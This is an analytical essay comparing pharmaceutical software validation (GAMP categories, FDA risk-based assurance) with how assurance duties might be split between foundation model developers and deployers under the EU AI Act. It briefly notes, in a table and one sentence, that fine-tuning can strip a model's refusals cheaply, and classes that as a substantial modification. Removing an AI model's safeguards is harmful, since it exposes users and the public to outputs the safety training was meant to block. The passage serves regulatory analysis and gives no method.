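# Dividing assurance duties between foundation model developers and deployers: the comparison with pharmaceutical software validation

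## How drug companies validate software, and how foundation models reach users

Computer system validation is the pharmaceutical industry's practice of gathering documented evidence that software does what its intended use requires. Drug companies apply it to the programs that run tablet presses, store laboratory results and record the release of batches for sale. They buy much of this software from outside suppliers, and since the 1990s the industry has settled on a convention for dividing the work with them. A company does little checking of its own on an operating system, more on a commercial product it has configured for its process, and the most on code written specifically for it.

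Artificial intelligence now has a similar supply chain. A few companies, the developers, train foundation models, which learn from broad data and which others can adapt to many tasks. Many more organisations, the deployers, put those models to particular uses, often after changing how they behave. Both groups can contribute assurance, meaning work such as testing, review, documentation and monitoring that gives justified confidence that a system is fit for its use. Drug companies and their suppliers have been dividing comparable work for three decades, so their practice is worth studying when deciding how much assurance should fall to developers and how much to deployers.

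### What validation is and who owes it

Drug companies always validate software for a particular purpose, whereas machine-learning engineers also use "validation" to mean checking a model on held-out data while they tune it. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance for makers of medical devices, defines validation as objective evidence that the software's specifications match users' needs and intended uses, and that the software can consistently meet those requirements. The FDA conceded that testing cannot go on forever, so a manufacturer builds up a "level of confidence" in the software, and the level it needs depends on how much harm a failure could do.

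Intended use means a specific task and its inputs, users and limits. A product can work as designed and still be unfit for a particular use. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (current good manufacturing practice, 2018) gives the example of a manufacturing execution system, the software that guides staff through making a batch. A company can show that this system meets all its specifications and still not know whether a particular batch record generated on it contains the right calculations, so somebody has to check the record too. The industry distinguishes between qualifying infrastructure and validating applications, as does the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the EU's guidance on computerised systems in drug manufacturing.

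Companies do all this because regulators require it. The "good practice" rules for making, testing and studying medicines are known together as GxP, and those for manufacturing as GMP. The American rule on computers, *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), dates from 1978. It requires a manufacturer to check its computers under a written programme and to verify their inputs and outputs as closely and as often as the system's complexity and reliability warrant. In Europe, the Commission requires that replacing a manual operation with software neither reduce product quality nor increase the overall risk of the process. The FDA reminds manufacturers that US federal law treats a drug as adulterated if the methods or controls used to make it fall short of GMP, so a company cannot excuse an unvalidated system by showing that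 the tablets had no defects.

A drug or device maker is responsible to the regulator for validating the software it uses, even if a supplier wrote the software and did much of the validation work. In *Good Practices for Computerised Systems in Regulated "GXP" Environments* (2007), the medicines inspectorates of PIC/S gave the company that uses a system "the ultimate responsibility" for having validation evidence ready for an inspector. The supplier of an off-the-shelf program may have no direct obligations to the regulator. In that case, according to the FDA's device guidance, the manufacturer has to judge whether the supplier's own work was adequate and decide what more to do.

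Validation continues after the system is running. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and traced 242 to software. In 192 of those, the defect was introduced by a change made after the product's first release. The figures are old and concern devices, not drugs, but they help explain why validation puts so much emphasis on change control. Under change control, a company records every change, including changes to settings, assesses how it affects the existing evidence, and retests where needed.

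### GAMP and the people who read it

None of these rules specifies how many tests a given program needs, so the industry uses Good Automated Manufacturing Practice (GAMP), a guide published by the engineering society ISPE. The validation consultant McDowall (2009) writes in *Understanding and Interpreting the New GAMP 5 Software Categories* that a group of volunteers in the UK wrote the first version in the early 1990s to control the suppliers of process equipment. PIC/S instead describes the purpose as helping software suppliers set up proper quality management. The fifth version, GAMP 5, came out in 2008, and ISPE revised it in 2022.

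GAMP is not law, and a company may depart from it if it can justify doing so. It carries weight because so many parties work from the same text. ISPE (2025) wrote its companion guide on artificial intelligence for regulated companies, suppliers, service providers and regulators, and the main guide has much the same readers. PIC/S reprinted the table of software categories from the fourth version for its inspectors. So a supplier can learn from GAMP what evidence its customers will ask for, and a customer can learn what an inspector will expect it to have added to that evidence.

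### The software categories

GAMP 5 sorts software into four categories, numbered 1, 3, 4 and 5. Category 1 is infrastructure, which includes operating systems, databases, programming languages, network tools and office packages. Companies qualify this software but do not validate it. A spreadsheet package belongs to category 1, but a spreadsheet that a chemist builds in it to calculate results is an application and belongs to one of the higher categories, depending on its complexity.

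Category 3 is a product that the company uses as supplied, such as the standard program that comes with a laboratory instrument. Staff still enter the names of authorised users, pick a default printer and choose a folder for the data. McDowall calls this run-time configuration, and it leaves the product in category 3 because it does not change how the software collects or analyses data. A product with many options also stays in category 3 if the company keeps the default settings.

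In category 4, the company uses the supplier's tools to configure the product to follow the company's own process. A typical example is a laboratory information management system, the database in which a laboratory tracks its samples and results, set up for the steps and approvals of one site. The category depends on what the buyer does with the software as well as on what the supplier sold. McDowall had worked on an application that was category 3 on one kind of mass spectrometer, where the laboratory used it as installed, and category 4 on another, where the laboratory configured electronic signatures.

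Category 5 is custom software, such as control code that an engineer writes for one production line. It also includes small pieces of code, such as a macro that a chemist writes inside a spectrometer's program or a script in a laboratory database's own language. Such scripting counts as custom code under GAMP 5, although suppliers like to describe it as configuration. McDowall warns buyers not to believe them, because the buyer has to answer to the inspector.

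Category 2 used to cover firmware, the software that comes preinstalled on an instrument's chips. ISPE dropped it in 2008, reasoning that firmware now ranges from simple fixed instructions to custom programs and that each kind fits another category. McDowall advised laboratories to keep it anyway for balances, pH meters and similar instruments. Only a service engineer can replace the chip in these instruments, and the US Pharmacopeia, which publishes standards for medicines, recommended qualification rather than full validation for them. He would treat any routines that users write on such an instrument as category 5.

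The table shows how the work divides at each level. It draws on the approach that PIC/S reprinted, on McDowall, and on the breakdown for laboratory systems in *Harmonizing USP &lt;1058&gt; and GAMP for Analytical Instrument Qualification* (Vuolo-Schuessler, Newton and colleagues, 2014).

| Category | Example | What the supplier's evidence covers | What the buyer must still specify and test |
|---|---|---|---|
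| 1, infrastructure | Operating system | The general working of the product, with very wide use behind it | Record the name, version and location; confirm correct installation; rely on tests of the application to exercise the rest |
| 3, used as supplied | An instrument's standard program | Functional specification, design, coding and testing of the product | Write down its own requirements; test against them in a single phase; consider an audit of the supplier if the use is critical and the product complex |
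| 4, configured | Laboratory records system set up for one site | The standard modules and the tools for configuring them | Do the same, and also record the configuration, assess its particular risks and test the configured process; normally audit the supplier if the use is critical and the product complex |
| 5, custom | Control code for one production line | Only what the programmers did for this one job | Audit the supplier; specify and test every custom part and the complete system; keep the source code under control |

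### Why the buyer's share grows

Part of the reasoning depends on other users' experience. The European Commission defines commercial off-the-shelf software as software whose fitness a broad spectrum of users has demonstrated. When thousands of laboratories run the same program, at least one will probably encounter a given fault, and the supplier can then correct it for all of them. Vuolo-Schuessler and colleagues call the risk of custom code high because there is no user experience to consult and no record of reliability.

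McDowall ranks the software categories by how much users can alter the software and so spoil the results, which he calls the "screwup factor". It is lowest for an operating system, which either works or does not. It rises with the number and power of the configuration tools, and is highest where users write code. He therefore advises keeping as many default settings as practicable and writing no software without a good business case.

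The argument from wide use is separate from the argument from buyers' alterations. Wide use is evidence about a product, but it applies to a new buyer only to the extent that the buyer runs the same version in much the same way. The buyer's alterations can introduce new faults that no other customer could have found. The two arguments nearly always agree for drug companies' software, because the most widely used software also tends to be the software that buyers alter least. It might matter a great deal which argument one relies on for another kind of product.

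Even for a standard product, a regulated company needs evidence that it can rely on the supplier. PIC/S expects the supplier to write tests against the functional specification, which describes what the product is supposed to do, and to try to make the software fail at its limits. The company is responsible for the tests against its own requirements. But its tests give limited assurance about the hidden functions and code of a complex system, and PIC/S repeats the FDA's principle that nobody can test quality into finished software. The company therefore has to examine how the supplier built the product.

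A drug company's supplier assessment can take the form of a questionnaire, an audit shared by several customers, a review of the supplier's certificates, or conversations with other users about known faults. The Commission lets the company decide whether an audit is needed based on its own risk assessment, but expects a formal agreement on who is responsible for what and expects the company to give inspectors the audit information if they ask. Inspectorates acknowledge that some suppliers do not respond to audit requests and that commercial secrecy makes complex products hard to assess. PIC/S notes that a British government committee called such products "software of uncertain pedigree". A quality certificate alone is unlikely to be enough for a critical system. Vuolo-Schuessler and colleagues also saw a danger in relying too much on the vendor. The US Pharmacopeia's chapter on laboratory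 instruments assumed that the vendor had done all the validation work, and they warned that a laboratory that followed it with more complex software could be exposed.

### How a foundation model reaches a user

A foundation model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In the first and longest stage of training, the developer of a language model feeds the network a huge amount of text, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the weights to make the right prediction more likely. The model's abilities come from these weights, not from rules someone wrote for grammar or chemistry, and engineers cannot read the weights the way programmers read source code.

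At this point the model can continue a text, but it does not dependably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones, so the developer trains it further. People or other models write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, and the training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Safety training, the part that concerns harm, teaches the model, for instance, to refuse a request for help with a weapon while still answering an innocent question that resembles it. Because this training adjusts the same weights that hold the rest of what the model has learned, there is no separate safety component that a customer could inspect or test by itself. The developer then tests the model and usually publishes some account of the results, which is the closest thing a deployer has to a supplier's validation file.

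Developers release foundation models in two main ways. With an application programming interface (API), the model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the deployer's software sends it text and receives text back. The developer can watch for misuse, add filters and replace the model with a newer one. With an open-weight release, the deployer downloads the weights and runs the model on machines it chooses. That copy stays the same until the deployer changes it, and the developer cannot correct it.

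Suppose a drug company's laboratory wants a model to help draft reports on failed tests. At a minimum, it would write a prompt, the text a model receives and responds to. Most deployers write a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that their software places before whatever the user types. The laboratory's system prompt might set out the report format and forbid the model to name a cause without evidence.

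The laboratory could add retrieval, in which its software searches a store of documents, such as procedures and earlier reports, and pastes the most relevant passages into the prompt. The model can then draw on text that was not in its training data. The laboratory could also connect tools, which are other programs that the model can call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the laboratory's software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. A tool might look up a sample in the laboratory database, or it might take an action, such as filing the finished report. Filters can screen the model's inputs and outputs. All of this is configuration, in the sense that it does not change the model's weights.

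Fine-tuning changes or adds to the model's weights. The laboratory would continue training the model on a few hundred of its past reports until it writes in the same style with less instruction. The laboratory can adjust all the weights, or freeze the originals and train a small additional set to work alongside them. A deployer with open weights can do this without asking anyone. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through their APIs, where the deployer supplies the examples and never handles the weights.

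### The question and four answers to it

Would the drug industry's way of dividing assurance duties work for the developers of foundation models and the organisations that prompt, wrap or fine-tune them? People disagree about what should determine each side's share.

One way to divide assurance duties is to apply the GAMP tiers directly. A deployer should then specify and test more if it configures the model than if it uses it as supplied, and more still if it fine-tunes it. Another approach is to go by use, so that a lightly prompted model in a critical task, where an error can directly harm people, product quality or the integrity of records, needs more work than a heavily altered one in a harmless task. ISPE leaned this way in 2022, when it presented software category as just one factor among several, according to *What You Need to Know About GAMP® 5 Guide, 2nd Edition* (Wyn and Clark,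 2023). A third approach, based on knowledge and control, would place most duties on the developer, who trained the model and can see and change what deployers cannot. The strictest approach is to keep generative models, those that compose text or other output, out of critical decisions altogether. European regulators proposed this for drug manufacturing in a draft that was still not final in November 2026, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Bhandari, 2026).

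## The case for scaling effort to how far the model is changed

The simplest way to borrow from the drug industry is to keep its software categories and fit foundation models into them. A base model that the deployer uses as supplied would be category 3. A model that the deployer prompts or gives its own documents would be category 4, and one that it fine-tunes would be category 5. The deployer's share of the assurance work would grow with each category.

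### How the tiers would apply

The laboratory that wants help drafting reports on failed tests might have its staff type questions into the developer's standard product with its default settings. In that case, the laboratory would write down what it needs, test the product against those needs in a single phase, and rely on the developer's testing for the rest. Once it writes a system prompt, connects a store of procedures or lets the model look up samples, it has fitted the product to its own process. It would then record the prompt, documents and tool settings, assess what could go wrong with this configuration, and test it as a whole.

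If the laboratory fine-tuned the model on past reports, it would treat the training examples and the new weights much as a drug company treats custom source code. It would examine how the developer built the base model, review and keep the examples, test the complete system, and repeat the training only under change control.

Few real deployments would fall purely in category 4, because GAMP sorts individual components rather than whole systems. A script that passes the model's requests to the laboratory database is custom code even if the laboratory has only configured the model. One could also put the base model in category 1 with the office packages, since it has no specific use until somebody builds something with it. The laboratory would then not have to test the model separately, but it would still have to validate whatever it built.

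Consultants who advise drug companies on validation have published similar mappings. These mappings are evidence of what practitioners do, but not of what an inspector would accept. ISPE is more cautious about relying on categories.

Still, the drug industry's reasons seem to carry over quite well. A popular base model has the benefit of wide use, but its other users do not share the laboratory's system prompt, and nobody else runs the laboratory's fine-tuned weights. A deployer who changes the weights has a model that the developer never tested. The deployer also knows what it changed and why, so it is the natural party to record the change. If deployers have to pay for checking their own changes, they have a reason to make fewer of them, as McDowall advised laboratories to do.

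Hacker and Holweg, a legal scholar and a professor of operations management, add a practical argument in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They propose that the developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and that whoever adapts it test the adapted version in its intended setting. If the deployer keeps a copy of the base model, it can run the same test on both. A harmful output that appears only in the adapted version probably comes from the adaptation. Drug companies and their suppliers already divide testing in much the same way.

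### The European Union's one-third rule

The law closest to this approach is the EU's AI Act, which regulates foundation models as "general-purpose AI models". Its terms differ from those used so far. A model's "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A "deployer" is roughly a professional user of a finished system. A company that builds a product around someone else's model is normally a provider of the system but not of the model.

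Model providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate their models, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. In the European Commission's view, set out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the company significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as an indication of such a change. If the modification takes more than a third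 of the compute used to train the original model, the company probably counts as a provider.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of the compute at which a model is legally presumed to belong to the relevant class. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (a third of 10²⁵) if the original model poses systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² (a third of 10²³) if it does not. Most models in each class took more compute than the class minimum, so a modifier who lacks the information usually faces a lower threshold than one who has it.

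A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on only part of a provider's duties. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

The rule applies only to parties other than the original developer. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer must keep its documentation current through its own changes, however small. If a deployer fine-tunes through the developer's API, it may be unclear which of them has modified the model. The Commission would decide case by case and may consider who controls the model's weights.

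The rule did not change in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change for modifiers. The amendments did postpone the separate rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on an internal note, lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raised the 10²⁵ figure, the fallback based on it would rise too, but the one-third fraction would stay the same.

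Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission seems occupied with the large developers for now, and companies that fine-tune those developers' models do not yet know how strictly it will interpret the guidelines. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

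### The arithmetic for a small fine-tuning run

For large language models of the usual design, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. The factor is six because the computer performs about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how the weights should change.

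Suppose the laboratory downloads a model with 8 billion parameters that the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. The laboratory trains the model five times over on 400 past reports of about 5,000 tokens each, for a total of 10 million tokens. This fine-tuning takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 500,000 times less than the threshold. Freezing the original weights and training a small added set would take even fewer. If the laboratory didn't know how the developer trained the model and had to use the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²², its fine-tuning would still be about 70,000 times below it.

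The Commission also lets companies estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed used. In one example, it assumes a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. On one such chip, the laboratory's fine-tuning would take about 16 minutes, while reaching the threshold would take about 15 years.

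The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so when a deployer trains all the weights, the rule depends only on whether it used more than a third as many tokens as the developer did, counting repeated passes over the same text. Here the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, and to reach it the laboratory would have to train on its 400 reports two and a half million times.

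The Commission admits that few modifications may meet the criterion today and calls it primarily forward-looking. More may meet it in future, because developers now use a large part of their compute after the first stage of training. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate of 40% for OpenAI's o1 model. A well-funded company that did comparable work on someone else's model could exceed the one-third threshold, but a laboratory modifying a model with a few hundred reports will not.

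### What a compute threshold does well

A company can use a one-line formula to calculate whether it will cross the threshold before it starts training, and the Commission requires the estimate to be accurate only to within 30%. Neither the company nor the regulator has to argue about how much the model's character has changed. Setting the threshold as a fraction also avoids penalising people who modify large models, since training a larger model on the same text takes more compute.

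The rule places very little burden on small firms, as the European Commission intended. In its answers to frequent questions, the Commission defends the high threshold as a way to let most companies build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, by a group of compliance professionals (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), describes two businesses that benefited in this way. One is an IT company that sells a platform of chatbots built on GPT-4, with its own prompts and retrieval from customers' documents. The other is Unique AI, a Swiss firm whose agents help banks with investment research and checks on customers. Both concluded that they were not providers of the underlying models, since neither had altered the model in a way that mattered under the Act.

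The Commission's rule, however, is an odd match for the GAMP tiers. GAMP 5 counts even a short macro as custom software, so the laboratory's fine-tuned model would be custom too, but by the Commission's measure the laboratory has barely changed the model. Although both schemes scale duties to change, GAMP 5 goes by the kind of change and the Commission by its size, so they lead to opposite results for nearly all fine-tuning.

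The Commission uses the one-third rule to decide who must document and answer for a model as a product on the market, while GAMP helps a drug company decide how much evidence it needs that a system suits its intended use. A drug company that stays below the threshold must still validate its system to satisfy its regulator, so the one-third rule does not permit it to test less.

### The documentation gap

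The main objection to the rule is that when a modification falls below the threshold, a company further down the chain could receive a model that its official documentation no longer describes accurately. Fine-tuning on new data can change a model's biases and risks. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that a modifier who is not a provider has no duty under the model rules to update the model's documentation, and the original developer may not know about the modification.

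Orrick reads the Act as leaving the original developer responsible by default, unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. In practice this does little to close the gap, because the Act does not oblige modifiers to tell the developer anything, and a developer cannot document changes it has not heard about. The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will affect systemic risk, which suggests that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is hard to believe when a stranger has trained the model on data the developer has never seen.

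Contracts can help when the developer sells access. Orrick recommends that developers limit the kinds of fine-tuning customers may do and require them to report modifications, supply documentation and accept audits. Drug companies and their suppliers already sign similar agreements. But this approach works badly for open weights. A developer that releases a model under a free licence is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but it can lose the exemption if the licence restricts how people use or modify the model. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions for safety, though how far they can go is unsettled.

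It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes a model repeatedly must add the compute together. Orrick notes that the Commission has not specified this, and advises companies to keep a running total. The Commission's April 2025 draft would also have made a modifier a provider if its training was the first to push a model's combined training compute past 10²⁵ operations. Hacker and Holweg welcomed this condition as a way to stop companies from dividing the development of a very powerful model among themselves, but the final guidelines on modifiers do not include it.

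One reply to the objection is that deployers can keep records without being told to. Endal and colleagues describe a cautious approach, in which a company documents every adaptation as though it might count, and a more pragmatic one, in which it documents only those that have clearly changed the model's behaviour or risk. The IT company with the GPT-4 platform took the cautious approach, partly because its engineers needed most of the documentation anyway. In drug manufacturing, companies must already keep such a record under change control, so the gap there is mostly in what reaches the developer and other users. A deployer with no regulator of its own has no such habit.

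The objection seems right, but it supports adding a small duty rather than lowering the threshold. A short record of the base model's version, the training data and the tests would take the laboratory an afternoon to write. The Commission could ask every modifier for such a record without making any of them a provider.

### Compute combined with a check of consequences

Hacker and Holweg object more fundamentally to using compute to measure change at all. They were responding to the April 2025 draft, but the final guidelines kept the one-third figure. System prompts, filters and most retrieval involve no training, so compute cannot measure their effect. Even when a deployer does train the model, experiments on fine-tuning have found that small runs can change its behaviour a great deal.

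They consider treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests show that its risks have stayed the same. This would fit the Act's focus on risk, but they think it would be too demanding for companies that lack the staff to run such tests. Their own proposal, compute and consequence scanning, keeps the one-third threshold and adds a structured review of what the modification might cause. They take the method from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how easy they are to detect. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the compute threshold or if the scan revealed a major new risk.

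To apply the test, they order modifications from slight to deep. The slightest are writing prompts or adjusting a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. Retrieval comes next, followed by custom chatbots that combine retrieval with standing instructions, and then the various kinds of fine-tuning. The deepest is distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The table also gives the GAMP category each modification would have if the tiers applied directly.

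| Modification | Nearest GAMP category | Training compute | Usual result of compute and consequence scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts, default settings | 3 | None | No provider duties for the model |
| Temperature and similar settings | 3 or 4 | None | Insubstantial |
| Retrieval | 4 | Usually none | Insubstantial, unless the documents create a catastrophic risk |
| System prompt or custom chatbot | 4 | None | Insubstantial, unless the instructions create a major risk |
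| Fine-tuning on a small, ordinary dataset | 5 | Far below a third | Insubstantial, unless the data create a major risk |
| Training on ratings of the model's answers | 5 | Can exceed a third | Substantial, unless tests show that the risks are stable |
| Changing weights to remove refusals | 5 | Often far below a third | Substantial |
| Distillation | 5 | Varies | A new model, with a provider's full duties |

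The scan catches cases that a compute threshold misses. A company can strip out a model's refusals with so little training that it would not reach the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg would still make that company a provider. They would do the same for a company that fine-tuned a chatbot on news reports about named people, because the chatbot might then falsely accuse someone of a crime.

This approach loses some of the predictability that made the compute threshold attractive. In one of their examples, a factory gives a model retrieval over its maintenance manuals, the manuals are out of date, and a worker could die as a result. They conclude that the factory should not become a model provider, because the error lies in the choice of documents, the tests required of model providers would probably miss it, and the factory would be liable for the injury anyway. They would expect the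 scan to reveal major risks if the documents came from an atomic oversight agency instead. Both conclusions are sensible, but a company could not have reached them by measuring how much it had changed the model, because the weights are untouched in both cases. The cases differ in what the documents contain and what people will do with the answers.

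## The case for scaling effort to what the system is used for

The drug industry has been moving away from its own categories, even for ordinary software. ISPE still publishes them, but in 2022 it gave them a much smaller role, and the FDA's newest method for checking production software does not use them. Both bodies now want companies to start from what the software does in a process and what would happen if it failed. The same approach to foundation models would make a deployer's share of the work depend on the task it gives the model rather than on how much it has changed the model.

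### How ISPE demoted its own categories

Wyn and Clark explain that the 2022 revision of GAMP 5 treats categories 3 to 5 as a continuum and makes category one factor among several. A company should now scale its work to a system's overall effect on GxP activities, its complexity and its novelty. The business process matters most, so a system used to decide whether a batch can go on sale should get more work than one used to schedule staff training, regardless of who wrote the code.

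According to Ashworth's *When Is a Category Not a Category?* (2026), many companies labelled an entire system "standard" or "configured" and then used that label to decide which documents and tests to produce. ISPE was correcting this habit. Ashworth calls categorisation a useful starting point but "not a validation checklist".

The argument rests on ordinary risk analysis. For each possible failure in a process, a company asks how severe the harm would be, how probable the failure is, how likely someone is to detect it, and what could reduce the risk. A software category helps only with estimating the probability, because it roughly indicates how likely a component is to contain undiscovered defects once it is running. The severity of a defect depends on the process, which the category does not describe.

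Category is an imperfect guide even to probability. Ashworth describes four components that all need only configuration:

- One has an unusually complex configuration, so the company adds a formal review and extra tests.
- One comes from a less competent supplier, so the company watches the supplier's testing more closely.
- One has only just come onto the market, so the company tests more and gives extra support in the first weeks of operation.
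- One is an exact copy of a configuration that the company has already tested and used, so the company tests only the settings that differ.

ISPE has kept whole-system categories mainly to decide how closely to examine a supplier. Ashworth also allows them for a quick estimate of the work before the components are known. The tiers for foundation models would be reasonable for either purpose. However, a base model is extremely complex and often recently released, so by ISPE's measures it could be more prone to defects than other products in the same category.

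### The FDA's method, step by step

The FDA went further in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), first issued in September 2025 and reissued in February 2026. This nonbinding guidance covers the software that medical device makers use to run production and manage quality, not the software inside the devices, and it does not apply to drug manufacturers. The FDA names artificial intelligence and machine-learning tools among the things a manufacturer can assess this way. It also refers readers to the revised GAMP 5 for testing methods, and ISPE drew on the FDA's earlier work on software assurance when it revised that guide.

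The manufacturer first identifies the intended use of each feature, function or operation. Some functions are used directly in production or quality management, for example to inspect products or maintain a quality record. Others support that work, for example by testing the production software. Email and accounting programs normally fall outside the validation requirement. A single product can contain all three kinds of function, and the manufacturer can treat them differently.

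Next, the manufacturer considers how each function could fail and whether the failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. If so, the FDA calls the function a "high process risk". A failure can be foreseeable without being likely, as with a power cut. Functions that keep a critical temperature within limits are usually high risk, as are functions that accept or reject products with little or no human review. Functions that collect readings for someone to review, or that route complaints to the right department, usually are not. The FDA accepts that risk is a spectrum but uses two classes because it is mainly concerned with failures that could hurt a patient.

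The manufacturer then chooses assurance activities to match the risk. For a high-risk function, the effort should reflect how badly the device could harm someone. It might include scripted testing, in which testers follow written cases and compare the results with the expected ones. For other functions, testers might work without a script, exploring the software freely or using their knowledge of past faults to guess where it will fail. The FDA does not tie either method to one class of risk, and unscripted testing sometimes suits a high-risk function better.

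A manufacturer can also use the supplier's own validation as a starting point, and for some lower-risk functions that validation may be enough. The manufacturer may need to do less testing before using the software if it already inspects every product after the software has acted on it, or monitors the software for errors in operation.

Finally, the manufacturer records the intended use, the risk it found, the tests, any faults and how it dealt with them, and whether it concluded that the software is acceptable. It also records who did the work and when. The FDA wants no more evidence than the risk justifies, and it prefers logs the software already keeps over paper copies and screenshots.

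### The spreadsheet and the stock system

The FDA illustrates the method with a manufacturer that uses a commercial spreadsheet in a curing process, in which a material hardens under controlled conditions. If staff use the spreadsheet only to record times and temperatures, the manufacturer may only need to assess the supplier and install and configure the program. If the manufacturer adds a custom formula that calculates statistics from those readings to judge whether the process is working properly, it might need to do further validation.

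A company using GAMP's categories would also do more work on the formula, but the two approaches give different results in the FDA's other main example. A manufacturer's planning system automatically orders materials and sends them to the production line, and a qualified person checks the materials before use. The system could send the wrong material, but the person should reject it, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate and does a moderate amount of work.

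Suppose the system also checks the materials itself, and no qualified person looks at them first. The same mistake could end up in a finished device, so the manufacturer rates the function as high risk and chooses its tests according to the harm the device could do. It can still use its earlier work on the supplier, the barcode scanners and the material records. Both systems could be configured commercial products, and so belong to category 4, but the second is riskier because no qualified person checks the materials.

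The FDA applies the same reasoning to software changes. For certain devices that need its approval before sale, a manufacturer can usually mention a change to workflow software in its annual report. If the software automatically controls a critical temperature or pressure, a change to that function may require a separate notice to the FDA. The attention a change gets therefore depends more on what the software is used for than on the size of the change.

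For foundation models, the FDA's reasoning can lead to very different requirements from the tiers. Suppose the laboratory fine-tunes a model to put finished reports on failed tests into a consistent style, and a chemist compares every report with the original before signing it. Another laboratory gives an unaltered model a short prompt and lets it close investigations without review, after which the batch can go on sale. The tiers would require more work from the first laboratory because its fine-tuned model is in category 5. The FDA's reasoning would require more from the second, which seems clearly right because a mistake by its model could let a defective medicine reach the market.

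However, a human check should lower the risk rating only if the reviewer has evidence independent of the software's output. The qualified person in the stock example has such evidence because they examine the materials themselves. A chemist who reads a fluent draft without looking at the test data has none. To justify testing the model less, the laboratory would first have to show that its chemists have the data and enough time to use it.

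### Credibility for a particular context

For drugs, the FDA has proposed a similar method for AI. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft on models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The decisions it covers include those that companies make to comply with manufacturing rules. The FDA defines credibility as trust, established through evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use, so a model cannot be called credible in general. The context of use is the model's role and scope in answering a specific question.

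A company would work through seven steps: define the question, define the context of use, assess the model's risk, plan how to establish credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate. The ideas behind the first three steps come from an engineering standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices. Riskier models would need stricter tests and more documentation.

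The draft excludes drug discovery and uses that only make a company's operations more efficient, such as drafting a regulatory submission, provided they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. The laboratory's model would probably fall outside the draft's scope if it only edited a chemist's prose but, even with identical weights, would probably fall within it if its analysis helped decide whether a batch met its specification.

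The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft; the law firm Covington still described it as a draft in August 2026, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The plan for establishing credibility would also include a description of the model, its data and how it was trained. A company that trained a small model on its own measurements could write this easily, but one that bought access to a foundation model would have to ask the developer, who might not answer. A deployer can judge from the system's use how much evidence it needs, but may not be able to get that evidence.

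In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. It suggests rating each function by how far it directs or takes action and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting a mild steroid cream for poison ivy rates low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department rates high, even though both functions only give information.

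The FDA would evaluate the finished device as its maker has configured it, not the foundation model alone. The agency also suggests that developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model, which device makers could cite with permission. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. Each deployer would therefore add evidence for its own use to information that the developer had to supply only once.

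### Safety as a property of the model

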